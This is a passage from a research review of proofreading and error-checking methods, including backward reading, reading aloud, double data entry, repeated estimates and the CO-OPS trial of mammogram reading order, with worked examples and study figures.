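Edward Gibson and colleagues tested both terms in 2013. Readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often understood it as if the missing "to" were there. They were less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because people drop small words more often than they insert them. Readers took these sentences more literally when the experiment contained many other implausible ones. Huang and Staub caution that the questions in these experiments may have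 led people to guess deliberately what the writer meant, but they point to other evidence that readers make such inferences during normal reading.

Overlooking an error can be reasonable, as with a repeated "the". Readers often see a short word from the corner of the eye and then again when they look straight at it, so one copy may seem like two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens with 1% of single copies, and that one "the" in 1,000 is really doubled. Among 100,000 places where a "the" belongs, about 999 single copies will seem doubled, and 100 will be real doubles. A reader who dismisses the impression will be right ten times out of eleven. If one in 20 were doubled, there would be 950 false impressions and 5,000 real doubles, and dismissing the impression would usually be wrong. On this account, proofreaders should benefit from expecting errors, whichever direction they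 read in.

Readers' eye movements are hard to reconcile with this account. If readers perceive an error and then correct it, the error should at least briefly slow their eyes. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*, looked for such a delay with sentences like "The boy on sat the school bus." Fifty people judged whether each sentence was well formed, and another 63 read mainly for comprehension. The two groups missed 13.3% and 14.4% of the swaps, respectively, and wrongly rejected 6.7% and 7.7% of the correct sentences. People who noticed a swap slowed down at the word where the sentence went wrong. Those who missed it read that word as smoothly as in a correct sentence. They showed only scattered signs of disruption elsewhere, such as a longer total time on the first of the two swapped words in the first experiment.

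Huang and Staub suggest that readers recognize words one at a time but sometimes hold two of them briefly before fitting them into the sentence. A reader holding both "on" and "sat" can settle on the sensible order before their eye movements are disrupted. In a rival model, OB1-Reader, people recognize several words at once and can lose track of their order. Atanasov, Liversedge and Degno (2025), in *Word order effects in sentence reading*, found that swapped words disrupted reading only once the eyes had reached the first of the pair. They argue that this is evidence against parallel recognition, because a reader who had already identified the next words should have slowed down earlier.

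In both explanations, readers miss the error because of the surrounding sentence. In the French experiments that began this line of work, people wrongly accepted 12% to 16% of sentences that could be corrected by swapping two words, but only about 3% of sentences that no such swap would correct. In preliminary work by Huang and Staub, people still missed about 20% of the swaps when the words appeared on a screen one at a time, in the printed order.

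Reversing the words would remove the sensible sentence, but often also the evidence of the error. The faulty sentence becomes "bus school the sat on boy the" and the correct one becomes "bus school the on sat boy the", and a reader could not tell from the strings which is which. A reader could still spot a repeated "the", because the two copies stay side by side in either direction.

### Familiar text and one's own writing

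The University of Edinburgh argued for reading backwards because writers know their own work too well, which is a broader problem than predictable words. Experiments on this point have had conflicting results, partly because they tested different kinds of familiarity.

In 1983 the psychologist Betty Ann Levy found that people working under a time limit caught more spelling errors in passages they had already read than in new ones. A 1986 study by Levy and colleagues again found an advantage for familiar text. *Proofreading familiar text*, a follow-up to the 1983 work, corrected a possible flaw in the original design and found that people detected errors in familiar passages both faster and more accurately. Readers seemed to process familiar text more efficiently, which would leave them more attention for finding errors. They did not gain this advantage by skipping the visual details or the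 meaning.

Other researchers have found that familiarity makes people miss more errors. Harris and Perfetti report one suggested reason for the conflict. Readers in both experiments studied whole essays, but Levy's readers then proofread those essays, while readers in the conflicting experiment proofread only sentences taken from them. How people become familiar with a text may also matter. In later experiments, typing out a passage made people better at spotting misspellings in it, but composing an essay from its contents did not.

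The traditional advice is aimed at people who are familiar with a text because they wrote it. Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 that people caught 20% fewer errors in their own essay than in someone else's, but they had only about ten people per condition. A comparison of two separate groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. When a study this small does find an effect, it is likely to overstate its size. Pilotti and Chodorow found the opposite of Daneman and Stainton's result in 2009. In 2022, Burgoyne and colleagues reported two eye-tracking experiments that found no reliable effect of having written the text.

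Burgoyne and colleagues found that people who spent more time on the task caught more errors. The extra time may help, but careful people may also both take longer and notice more. Either way, the finding is a reason to give backward and forward readers equal time in a comparison.

The evidence that writers are especially likely to miss their own errors is therefore weak. There is better evidence that readers miss misspellings in predictable words, and it comes from people reading a text for the first time. If reading backwards helps by making words less predictable, it should help editors checking a stranger's manuscript as well as authors checking their own.

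### Errors that a loss of context should expose or hide

The table shows what these findings predict for a reverse-order pass, compared with a forward pass of equal effort. The predictions cover only the effect of losing context, not changes in speed, caution or fatigue.

| Error | Word by word | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-word error ("systim") | Somewhat easier to catch, mainly in predictable words | Little change |
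| Repeated small word ("the the") | Probably easier | Little change |
| Missing small word | Much harder | Little change |
| Swapped neighboring words | Much harder | Little change |
| Word error ("trial" for "trail") | Much harder | Little change if the sentence reveals it |
| Contradiction between sentences | Almost impossible to catch | Harder |

Reading in reverse is less certain to help with repeated words than with misspellings. It should help if readers overlook a second "the" because it makes no sense in the sentence, since reading in reverse removes that context. But readers may instead mistake two copies for one copy seen twice, which could also happen in reverse.

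Word-by-word reversal is thus best suited to errors that a spelling checker can also find, which people already catch most often. In Harris and Perfetti's first experiment, readers caught 83% of misspellings but only 52% of missing words, and word-by-word reversal would make missing words harder to find.

Reading backward sentence by sentence keeps the words within each sentence in order, so it avoids most of this damage but should do little to remove the expectations that hide errors. "Solar" still comes just before "systim", and "the boy" still comes before "on sat". Only expectations carried over from earlier sentences disappear. If the sentence-by-sentence version that Edinburgh recommends works, it is more likely because people read more slowly, pause between sentences or look at each one afresh.

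## Laboratory tests of reading backwards, aloud or in scrambled order

Researchers have rarely tested backward reading directly, by giving people the same faulty text to proofread in each direction. In a short paper published around 1991 in *Perceptual and Motor Skills*, David Riefer asked whether backward reading is an effective proofreading strategy. Searches of the web, the medical index PubMed and the preprint server arXiv found no openly available results from his study or any other direct test. Mouthaan and Vitello's list of topics in proofreading research includes typography, screens and paper, background noise, collaboration and the reader's age, but not reading order.

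In the experiments closest to backward reading, people read a passage with its words scrambled, see the words one at a time, or read aloud. Each method changes something that backward reading also changes, such as context or pace.

### Searching for letters in scrambled text

Most people find only four or five of the six *f*s in a sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study". They tend to overlook the ones in "of". Psychologists have used this kind of letter search as a simplified proofreading task because they can scramble the words and still know which letters people should find.

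In 1976 Alice Healy had people look for every *t* in a 100-word passage, with the words either in normal order or scrambled. They missed more in the normal passage. The word "the" contained 28% of the *t*s but accounted for 62% of the misses, so people were about four times as likely to miss a *t* there as elsewhere. Scrambling the words didn't significantly change the share of misses that occurred in "the".

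Healy's readers also went through the normal passage faster, which could explain why they missed more in it. Schindler (1978), in *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters*, gave people one minute for each passage, whether normal or scrambled. Two hundred students each searched five normal and five scrambled passages of 60 words, looking for a different letter in each. Most people needed less than the full minute, and Schindler encouraged them to check their work if they finished early. Scrambling moved the other words but left those containing the target letter in almost the same places on the page.

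The table has separate rows for function words, such as "of", "the" and "is", and content words, which carry most of the meaning. Those two rows count only the first target letter in each word.

| Letters missed | Normal order | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| In function words | 13.65% | 11.07% |
| In content words | 2.83% | 3.41% |
| All target letters | 7.14% | 6.54% |

With equal time, the overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the differences within each type of word were. Normal sentences made letters harder to find in function words and easier to find in content words. This may explain why an earlier experiment found normal text easier to search, since 19 of its 24 target words were content words.

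Scrambling removed only about a fifth of the misses in function words. The rest must have some other cause, such as the familiarity of the words or how briefly people look at them.

Schindler's figures also give a rough idea of whether people miss different letters in the two orders. Suppose that all words of the same type are equally hard and that luck on one pass doesn't affect the next. Readers would then miss about 0.70% of the letters after two passes in normal order, about 0.50% after two in scrambled order, and about 0.59% after one of each. The mixed figure is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so hardly any of the gain comes from readers missing different letters in each order. If the misses were independent across the whole text, readers would miss only 0.40% after one pass of each kind.

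Only 15 of the students' 3,569 mistakes involved circling a wrong letter. Proofreaders would probably raise more false alarms in scrambled text. The students could identify a *t* without context, but a proofreader needs context to tell whether "form" should be "from".

Half the students were told to read the passages. The others were told to search letter by letter and ignore the meaning, but they missed about as many letters. In a surprise test afterwards, students picked which of three words had appeared in a passage. They were right 63% to 67% of the time for normal passages and 58% for scrambled ones, compared with 33% for guessing, and the instructions again made no significant difference. Schindler suggested that reading may be partly an involuntary response to print, although the students may have ignored the instructions. If it is involuntary, people reading backwards may also keep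 recognizing whole words when they mean to inspect the letters.

Letter searches are a limited model of proofreading because the words in them are spelled correctly. Koriat and Greenberg (1991) reviewed experiments in which misspellings reduced or eliminated the extra misses in "the", apparently because they broke up its familiar pattern. People may notice "teh" more easily than the letter searches suggest. The searches are a closer match for slips such as "of" for "or", which leave another familiar word, but a proofreader can't recognize those slips without the surrounding sentence.

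### Isolating and inspecting words without reversal

Word-by-word reversal also makes people deal with each word separately. Dixon and Li (2013), in *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, isolated words without changing their order. People read a text on a screen one word at a time, at their own pace, pressing the *e* key if the word contained an *e* and the space bar if it didn't. Although they couldn't see neighboring words, they still missed more *e*s in function words, especially "the".

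The computer sometimes interrupted to ask people whether they had been concentrating. They found more letters when they were on task, but the extra misses in common words did not shrink, so wandering attention doesn't seem to explain them. The pattern was the same in both experiments, though only nine people did the letter task in the first. The words appeared in their normal order, so readers could still use context to predict them. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether making people stop at every word is enough.

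People also read differently when they check for spelling mistakes. In the eye-tracking study *One page of text*, people checking spelling took longer over a text than people reading normally and understood less of it. Rare words slowed the checkers down more than in normal reading, as in Schotter and colleagues' experiments. So did long words, which suggests that the checkers were inspecting words rather than reading for meaning.

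Those people were reading forwards. The University of Washington handout recommends backward reading because it turns attention from meaning to individual words, but a clear instruction to check spelling seems to have some of the same effect. An experiment that compared backward proofreading with ordinary forward reading would therefore mix the effect of the instruction with the effect of the reversal. To separate them, the forward group needs to be looking for spelling errors too.

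### Reading aloud and hard-to-read type

The evidence for reading aloud is more encouraging. Cushing and Bodner's *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* (2022) compared reading aloud with reading silently and with reading in a deliberately awkward typeface. Nebel describes the second of their two experiments in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*. The same people proofread passages in all three ways. Each passage contained one to five errors of grammar or word choice, selected because standard spelling and grammar checkers are less likely to find them. People did far better reading aloud than in either of the other conditions.

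The awkward typeface, Sans Forgetica, was meant to slow people down so that they couldn't read past errors automatically. The CUNY Graduate Center makes a similar argument for backward reading. If the typeface did slow people down, its failure suggests that a slower pace alone is not enough. Mouthaan and Vitello also found only limited evidence that typefaces affect proofreading. The University of Edinburgh recommends both reading aloud and printing the text in a different typeface, but the evidence for reading aloud is better. However, an ordinary change of typeface is much milder than Sans Forgetica and could work differently.

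The advantage of reading aloud may come from the extra time it takes, because people usually speak more slowly than they read silently. A stricter comparison would let silent readers use the time they save to reread the text. False alarms also matter, because hearing a sentence might make readers more suspicious of correct but clumsy phrasing.

Reading aloud should expose different errors than word-by-word reversal does. In the pencil problem's sentence, "The shop recieves £75 form its sales", "recieves" sounds like "receives", so saying it helps mainly by making the reader look more closely. But "form its sales" sounds wrong if the reader says "form". A reader who expects "from" may say that instead without noticing, whereas a text-to-speech program would say "form". Reading aloud keeps the grammar that word-by-word reversal destroys, so its success with errors of grammar and word choice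 is not evidence that reversal works.

People in Cushing and Bodner's experiment did not notice how much reading aloud had helped them. They rated it about the same as silent reading both before the experiment and after proofreading both ways. Mouthaan and Vitello similarly warn that people's preferences for typefaces and text sizes don't necessarily match their performance. A writer's impression that reading backwards works is therefore weak evidence that it does. Writers could learn more by planting errors in two similar texts and counting how many they find with each method.

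The benefit of reading aloud may also depend on how well someone reads. Moran, in *Connections Between Reading and Successful Revision*, studied students who reread their drafts aloud while revising. Doing so appeared to help those with adequate or better reading skills write stylistically stronger essays, but it did not appear to help poor readers. Moran measured essay quality, which depends on much more than how many errors a writer catches.

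### How finding one error can hide another

Readers miss some errors because they have just found a different one. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality on an image makes them more likely to miss a second. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019) tested for the same effect in people searching for typos, first in paragraphs and then in lists of words. Finding an obvious typo, such as "carpeb" for "carpet", made people less likely to find a subtle one, such as "mitsake" for "mistake".

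There were two main explanations for why finding one typo might make people miss another. Keeping the first typo in mind might use up memory needed for the rest of the search, or finding it might satisfy people that they had done enough. The eye movements fit the second explanation better. After finding the obvious typo, people responded faster, spent less time looking at the subtle one and went back to it less often.

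Schindler's students showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale when a word contained the target letter twice. In normal text, they missed 2.71% of the first occurrences and 10.54% of the second. Schindler suggested that they might have stopped searching a word after finding one letter, or that circling the letter briefly interrupted the search. In scrambled text, they missed 3.73% and 9.14%, a smaller but still large gap.

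Reading direction could affect which typos people miss in this way, because it determines which they meet first. Some of the word lists ran in a straight line and others were scattered around the screen. Gloskey (2018) found in *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* that the layout made no difference to how often finding one typo led people to miss another. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on following a line from left to right or on the meaning of a sentence. Nobody in these experiments had to search in reverse, though, so they don't show what a second pass in the other direction would add.

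As an invented example, suppose every paragraph contains one obvious typo and one subtle one, and the subtle one comes first in half the paragraphs. A reader always finds the obvious typo, but finds the subtle one 50% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second.

If the reader marks errors without correcting them, two forward passes miss 49% of the subtle typos that follow an obvious one and 25% of those that come before it, or 37% overall. One pass in each direction misses 35% of each kind, so reversing the second pass catches two more subtle typos in every hundred.

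Correcting the text between passes catches more errors. The obvious typos are then gone, so the second pass finds half of the remaining subtle ones in either direction, and the reader misses 30% overall. This assumes that a corrected error no longer affects the search. A reader who remembers correcting many typos might still feel that the job is done, and reversing the order wouldn't necessarily change that.

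### "Recieves", "form" and the spelling checker

A spelling checker will usually flag "recieves" but not a misspelling that is itself a real word, such as "form" for "from". McNaughton, Hughes and Ofiesh (1997), in *Proofreading for Students With Learning Disabilities*, estimated that such errors may make up as much as 31% of the spelling errors made by students with learning disabilities. In another study they describe, spelling checkers missed a third of students' spelling errors for this reason.

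McNaughton and colleagues prepared passages of about 200 words, each with 20 errors, to train and test students. Twelve of the errors were non-words, and eight were real words that were wrong in context. After a spelling check, reading backwards word by word would find little, but reading backwards sentence by sentence could still catch some of the real-word errors.

McNaughton and colleagues taught three high school students a five-step strategy that starts with the spelling checker and later has the student correct additional errors. All three finished with error rates within the range of students without learning disabilities. With so few students and several changes at once, the study can't show which step helped. Its design drew on research suggesting that people find more errors when they search one small area at a time and follow an orderly path. McNaughton and colleagues took this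 to mean proofreading sentence by sentence.

Mouthaan and Vitello tentatively suggest using software to mask parts of a text, which would let a proofreader see one sentence at a time while still reading forwards. A trial could compare this with a sentence-by-sentence reverse pass of equal length, using the same mask. Both groups would see each sentence in isolation, so any difference between them would come from the reading order. The texts should include contradictions between sentences as well as spelling mistakes, because a reader going backwards reads a claim before the statements that lead up to it.

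## Laboratory studies of redoing work instead of rereading it

In re-derivation, the checker works out a result before seeing the original, so the original can't suggest what the answer should be. For example, someone checking "12 × 15 = 170" can cover the 170 and do the multiplication again. They then only have to notice that 180 and 170 are different numbers, which a computer can do, instead of noticing that the line is wrong as they reread it.

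This advantage disappears if the checker sees the first answer too early. A person who knows the answer should be 170 may stop calculating as soon as the work seems to be leading to that number.

### Typing the same data twice

The clearest experiments come from data entry, where people copy answers from paper forms into a computer. In double entry, they type everything twice, and the computer shows where the two versions differ. In visual checking, they type everything once, then compare their entries with the forms by eye. Both methods use the same forms, so neither gives the checker extra information about the right answers.

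Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry with no check. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry. The errors gave 66% of the visual checkers a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. Some of these values were wrong by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

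Barchard's laboratory also has more detailed figures, covering 215 students who followed the same procedure. Each of them had 1,260 values to enter.

| | Double entry | Visual checking | Single entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors left | 0.38 | 10.21 | 11.59 |
| Average time (minutes) | 48.1 | 37.2 | 30.6 |

If all three groups initially typed equally well, visual checking removed about 12% of the errors and double entry about 97%. Double entry took 29% longer than visual checking, but it removed more errors per extra minute compared with single entry, about 0.64 versus 0.21 for visual checking. Extra time alone is therefore unlikely to explain why double entry removed more errors.

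The computer may explain some of the double-entry group's gain, because it found every mismatch for them and flagged values outside the permitted range, while the visual checkers had to find their errors unaided. The experiment had no group that typed the data twice and compared the two versions by eye, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from retyping.

### The same person or someone else

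Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) compared double entry with a method common in Japan, in which one person reads the typed data aloud and another compares it with the original form. They studied two data-entry operators working on Japan's kidney transplant registry, who made 358 errors in 104,720 fields, a rate of 0.34%. They tried each method with the operator who had typed the data and with a different one.

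| Share of errors found | Same operator | Different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Double entry | 69.0% | 88.3% |

Retyping the data (double entry) instead of reading it aloud raised the detection rate by about 29 percentage points, and changing the operator raised it by about 19. An operator who retyped their own work found more errors than a different operator who read it aloud. Double entry took 74.8 hours in total, and reading aloud took 57.9. But two rounds of reading aloud by different operators would find only about 84% of the errors if their misses were independent, which is less than one round of double entry by a different operator.

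The same figures show that the two typings were far from independent. Double entry can miss an error only if the second typing repeats it or if someone resolves the mismatch by choosing the wrong value. Operators who retyped their own work missed 31% of their errors. They had mistyped only 0.34% of all fields, so an independent second typing would hardly ever have repeated an error. Some digits on the forms may have been hard to read, or an operator may have misunderstood a code and applied it the same way twice. A different operator still missed 11.7% of the errors, which would make sense if the forms themselves caused some of them.

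A later experiment showed that people can also make mistakes after the computer has found a mismatch. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. When students using it left an error, they had always made the two versions match each other but not the paper form, sometimes introducing a new error.

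Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person correct the mismatches, as some clinical research already does. The review *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes double entry as two people typing independently and a third resolving the differences. The third person has no entries of their own to defend and can go straight to the form.

Results for reading aloud have been less consistent. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) favored it over visual checking in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*. In the 2019 experiment, reading aloud alone was often substantially more accurate than reading aloud with a partner, but reading alone was more accurate than visual checking for only one type of data. On speed, *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) reports that some studies found double entry slower than other methods and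 at least one found it faster.

Removing more errors doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of a drug for intestinal worms. Double entry reduced errors but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how the researchers classified the drug's effectiveness.

### Checking arithmetic by another route

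Retyping a form uses the same method twice, but someone checking arithmetic can also use the inverse operation. A person who misremembers 12 × 15 as 170 might well do so again when repeating the multiplication. Dividing 170 by 12 involves different steps, so they are less likely to repeat the mistake.

Checking work by a different method doesn't help if the same misunderstanding affects both methods. Suppose a student thinks that (*x* + 3)² equals *x*² + 9. If asked to check the expansion by factoring, the student may turn *x*² + 9 back into (*x* + 3)² and conclude that it was right. Expanding a second time would give the same wrong result. Substituting a number works better. When *x* = 1, the original expression equals 16 and the student's expansion equals 10, and the student can see that they differ without knowing the correct rule.

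Someone checking a spreadsheet has a similar choice. They can reread the formulas one by one, but a formula that leaves out the last row of a column can look normal. They can instead add up the row totals and the column totals separately and compare the two grand totals, which will usually differ if one formula omits a row. The grand totals will still agree if someone typed £500 instead of £50 into a cell, because both include the wrong number, so the checker has to go back to the invoice to find that mistake.

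### Two guesses from one person

When no second person is available, the value of redoing work depends on how much someone's second attempt differs from their first. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to estimate the same unknown quantity twice. The results show how much one person's errors repeat, but they don't measure how often people detect errors, because the task is estimation.

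In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess to each question. One group gave it immediately and another three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, report the mean squared errors, which are the averages of the squared distances between the guesses and the truth. The last row of the table is calculated from those figures.

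| Mean squared error | Second guess at once | Second guess after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 555 | 542 |
| Second guess | 638 | 610 |
| Average of the two guesses | 508 | 447 |
| Average if the errors were unrelated | 298 | 288 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, so replacing the first guess with the second would have reduced accuracy. Averaging the two reduced the error of the first guess by about 8% when people guessed again immediately and by about 18% when they guessed again three weeks later.

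A short calculation shows how much the two guesses had in common. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors of the two guesses, counted as positive when a guess is too high and negative when it is too low. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be their mean squared errors, and let *C* be the average of *e*₁ × *e*₂. Expanding the square gives

mean squared error of the average = ¼(*M*₁ + *M*₂) + ½*C*

*C* is large when people tend to be wrong in the same direction both times, and it corresponds to the covariance for two proofreading passes. If the errors were unrelated, *C* would be zero. The table implies that *C* was about 420 when people guessed again at once and about 318 when they guessed again after three weeks. Waiting reduced *C* by only about a quarter, presumably because people forgot their first answers but still had the same mistaken ideas about airports.

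Later studies found smaller gains from guessing again immediately. Figures that Steegen and colleagues collected from two of these studies imply improvements of about 4% and 2% over the first guess, and the 2% gain was not statistically significant. Steegen and colleagues then ran a larger replication, registering their plan before collecting data. Their *Corrigendum* (2015) gives final samples of 471 people who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy in both groups, so the effect seems to be real, though the gain from an immediate second guess is probably smaller than Vul and Pashler's results suggested.

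### Asking people to assume they were wrong

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first without a delay. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. About half the students later dated the events again without special instructions. The others saw their first answers and had to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether each date was too early or too late, and make a new guess.

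Averaging a student's first guess at a date with a second guess made without special instructions improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The gain was 4.1 points when students were told to assume their first guess was wrong, and 7.1 points when the first guess was averaged with another student's first guess instead. Errors partly cancel when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the true date. This happened in 17.6% of pairs from two students, 13.6% of pairs made under the instruction to assume an error, and 7.9% of pairs in which a student simply guessed again. Some students answered the questions in a random order and others in the reverse order, which made no difference to the results.

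White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, objected to Herzog and Hertwig's measure of the gain, which was each student's median change in error across the 40 dates. Students without the special instruction repeated their first answer 20% of the time, and each repetition counted as a change of zero. If a student's average was better than the first guess on 18 dates, the same on 8 and worse on 14, the median change would be zero, even though more dates improved than got worse. Students told to assume their first answer was wrong almost never repeated it, so this affected them much less.

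White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By this measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from a typical error of about 131 years, and the special instruction made no difference. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but replied that reluctance to change an answer is a real part of how people think, so an accuracy measure need not exclude it.

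That is a fair defense of their measure, but it leaves little evidence that thinking of reasons for an error improves the new guesses. The instruction clearly made people give different answers more often. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, a later study of estimation, describes continuing controversy over how to measure the benefit of a person's second guess and how robust that benefit is. There is less dispute that asking someone else helps more.

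Practice can remove the benefit of repetition. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Beginners benefited from averaging their own answers. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, although averaging different people's answers still did. An expert who checks their own work may therefore get the same result twice and learn little from the agreement.

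### From estimates to errors

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, studied a task closer to checking, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs three times in a single session. Combining each person's answers improved accuracy, and three answers worked better than two. Combining answers from different people worked better still. In another experiment, spreading the three attempts over three weeks brought no additional benefit, unlike in Vul and Pashler's study.

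When people compare pairs of faces, their mistakes seem to vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier experiment in which people judged about 90% of the pairs correctly on each of three days, but only 75% to 80% correctly on all three. That second figure would have been 90% if they had missed the same pairs each day, and about 73% if their misses had been independent. Many of the mistakes were evidently lapses that a second look could correct.

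A person can get the pencil problem wrong through a lapse or a misreading. Someone who mistakenly writes 170 for 12 × 15 will probably get 180 the next time, or at least a different wrong number, and either answer would show that something was wrong. But someone who overlooks the words "less 10%" may overlook them every time.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people solve the problem twice. Everyone multiplies correctly, but on each attempt, 20 of them forget the discount. If the errors on the two attempts are independent, 64 people get £72 twice, 4 get £80 twice, and 32 get two different answers. About 94% of the people whose answers agree are right. Now suppose 16 of the 20 who forget the discount on the first attempt forget it again on the second. Then 76 people get £72 twice and 16 get £80 twice, so only 83% of those whose answers agree are right. Since 80% were right on the first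 attempt, agreement adds very little evidence that an answer is right. The same problem arises when a language model gives the same answer to a question several times.

The people who got £72 and £80 should also not average them, because the result, £76, is certainly wrong. With an exact calculation, a second attempt is useful because the checker can go back to the question if the two answers differ. To find a forgotten discount, it is better to reread the question and list its conditions before recalculating, or to give the question to someone who has not seen the first solution.

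### The cost of starting again

Redoing a task can take as long as doing it the first time. In Barchard's figures, double entry took over 50% longer than single entry. Students found double entry more boring but visual checking more frustrating, even though visual checking was quicker.

The second attempt also introduces new errors. If the operators in Kawado and colleagues' study typed as accurately the second time, they would again have made about 358 errors. Even if 31% of these repeated the original ones, roughly 250 would remain, most of them probably in fields that had been right. Each mismatch in such a field is a false alarm about the original data. It is quick to resolve when the form is at hand, but a disagreement between two long calculations may take hours to trace. Hospitals face a similar choice in deciding whether a second nurse should recalculate a dose or look over the first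 nurse's calculation.

Some work can't be checked by redoing it because the original is gone. A researcher who wrote down the wrong temperature last Tuesday can't measure that day's temperature again, and retyping the notebook will only copy the mistake. Other work has more than one acceptable result. Two careful attempts at the same paragraph would differ in almost every sentence, and the differences wouldn't show which sentences contained errors. A writer can still redo the parts that have definite answers, by recalculating figures, looking up dates again, or retyping a quotation from the source and having a computer compare the two versions.

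## Trials and observations in screening, medication and code review

The largest trial of changed review order used breast X-rays (mammograms). In England's National Health Service, two readers check each woman's mammograms for signs of cancer. Both work through the same batch, normally in the same order. If readers lose concentration as they go, both will be less attentive when they reach the mammograms at the end of the batch. With the order reversed for one reader, that reader would see them while still fresh.

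### The CO-OPS trial

In the CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this idea at 46 screening centers. The trial covered a year's work by 360 readers, in batches with a median of 35 women. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. Because both readers went backwards in some batches, a reader going backwards couldn't tell whether the other was doing the same.

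When the two readers disagreed about whether to recall a woman for further tests, a third reader or a group decided. A cancer counted as detected only if a biopsy or surgery confirmed it. The trial included 1,194,147 women.

| | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
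| Recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Every woman had two readings in both groups, so the reading effort was the same. Reversing the order made no significant difference to any of the three rates. The disagreement rate tested the proposed mechanism. If fresh readers had been catching cancers that tired colleagues missed, readers working in opposite orders should have disagreed more often.

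The null result makes sense if attention does not fade. If a reader is as likely to miss a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first, reading order does not change the chance that both readers miss it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked for fading attention in an unplanned analysis of first readers' decisions. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth case as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% interval 0.929 to 1.048). First readers went backwards through about half the batches, so a difference between morning and afternoon patients is unlikely to have hidden a decline.

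This unplanned analysis is better evidence about attention than the main comparison, because reversing the order gains little even when attention fades a lot. Suppose each reader's miss rate rose steadily from 10% at the start of a batch to 30% at the end, and all cancers were otherwise equally hard to see. Two readers working in the same order would both miss about 43 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with about 37 for two working in opposite orders. Among 600,000 women, using opposite orders would find roughly 36 more cancers, too few to distinguish from chance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or about 300 in a group that size.

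The main comparison therefore rules out the gain the researchers hoped for, but not the gain that a substantial loss of attention would produce. The analysis by position does rule out a loss that large, because a single reader's detection rate falls by 22% over the batch in the example, and the interval only includes falls of up to about 7%. NIHR, the public body that funded the research, concluded that readers show no loss of vigilance up to about 40 cases.

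The share of women that the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the fortieth case. Readers found just as many cancers, so they were raising fewer false alarms. The trend continued in longer batches, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that reading up to 60 cases in one batch is probably beneficial.

This change in caution did not affect how often the two readers disagreed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that readers differ in what they find suspicious, so two readers may recall different women even when both are cautious. The expected effect is also tiny. If recall rates fell steadily from 6.4% to 4.6% for both readers, and their decisions were otherwise independent, reversing one reader's order would raise the disagreement rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. Reversal could still affect which women are recalled, because under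 the usual arrangement both readers are most inclined to recall the women at the start of a batch. A teacher marking exam scripts might have a similar reason to vary the order, even if tiredness never caused a missed mistake.

Earlier laboratory experiments on repetitive searching found that people detect less as time passes. Screening readers may be different because they are experienced specialists and real patients depend on them. The batches may also be too short, since forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes and the decline in the laboratory is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes. But reversal did not help later in the day either, as the detection rate was 0.85% in both groups for batches that neither reader examined first that day.

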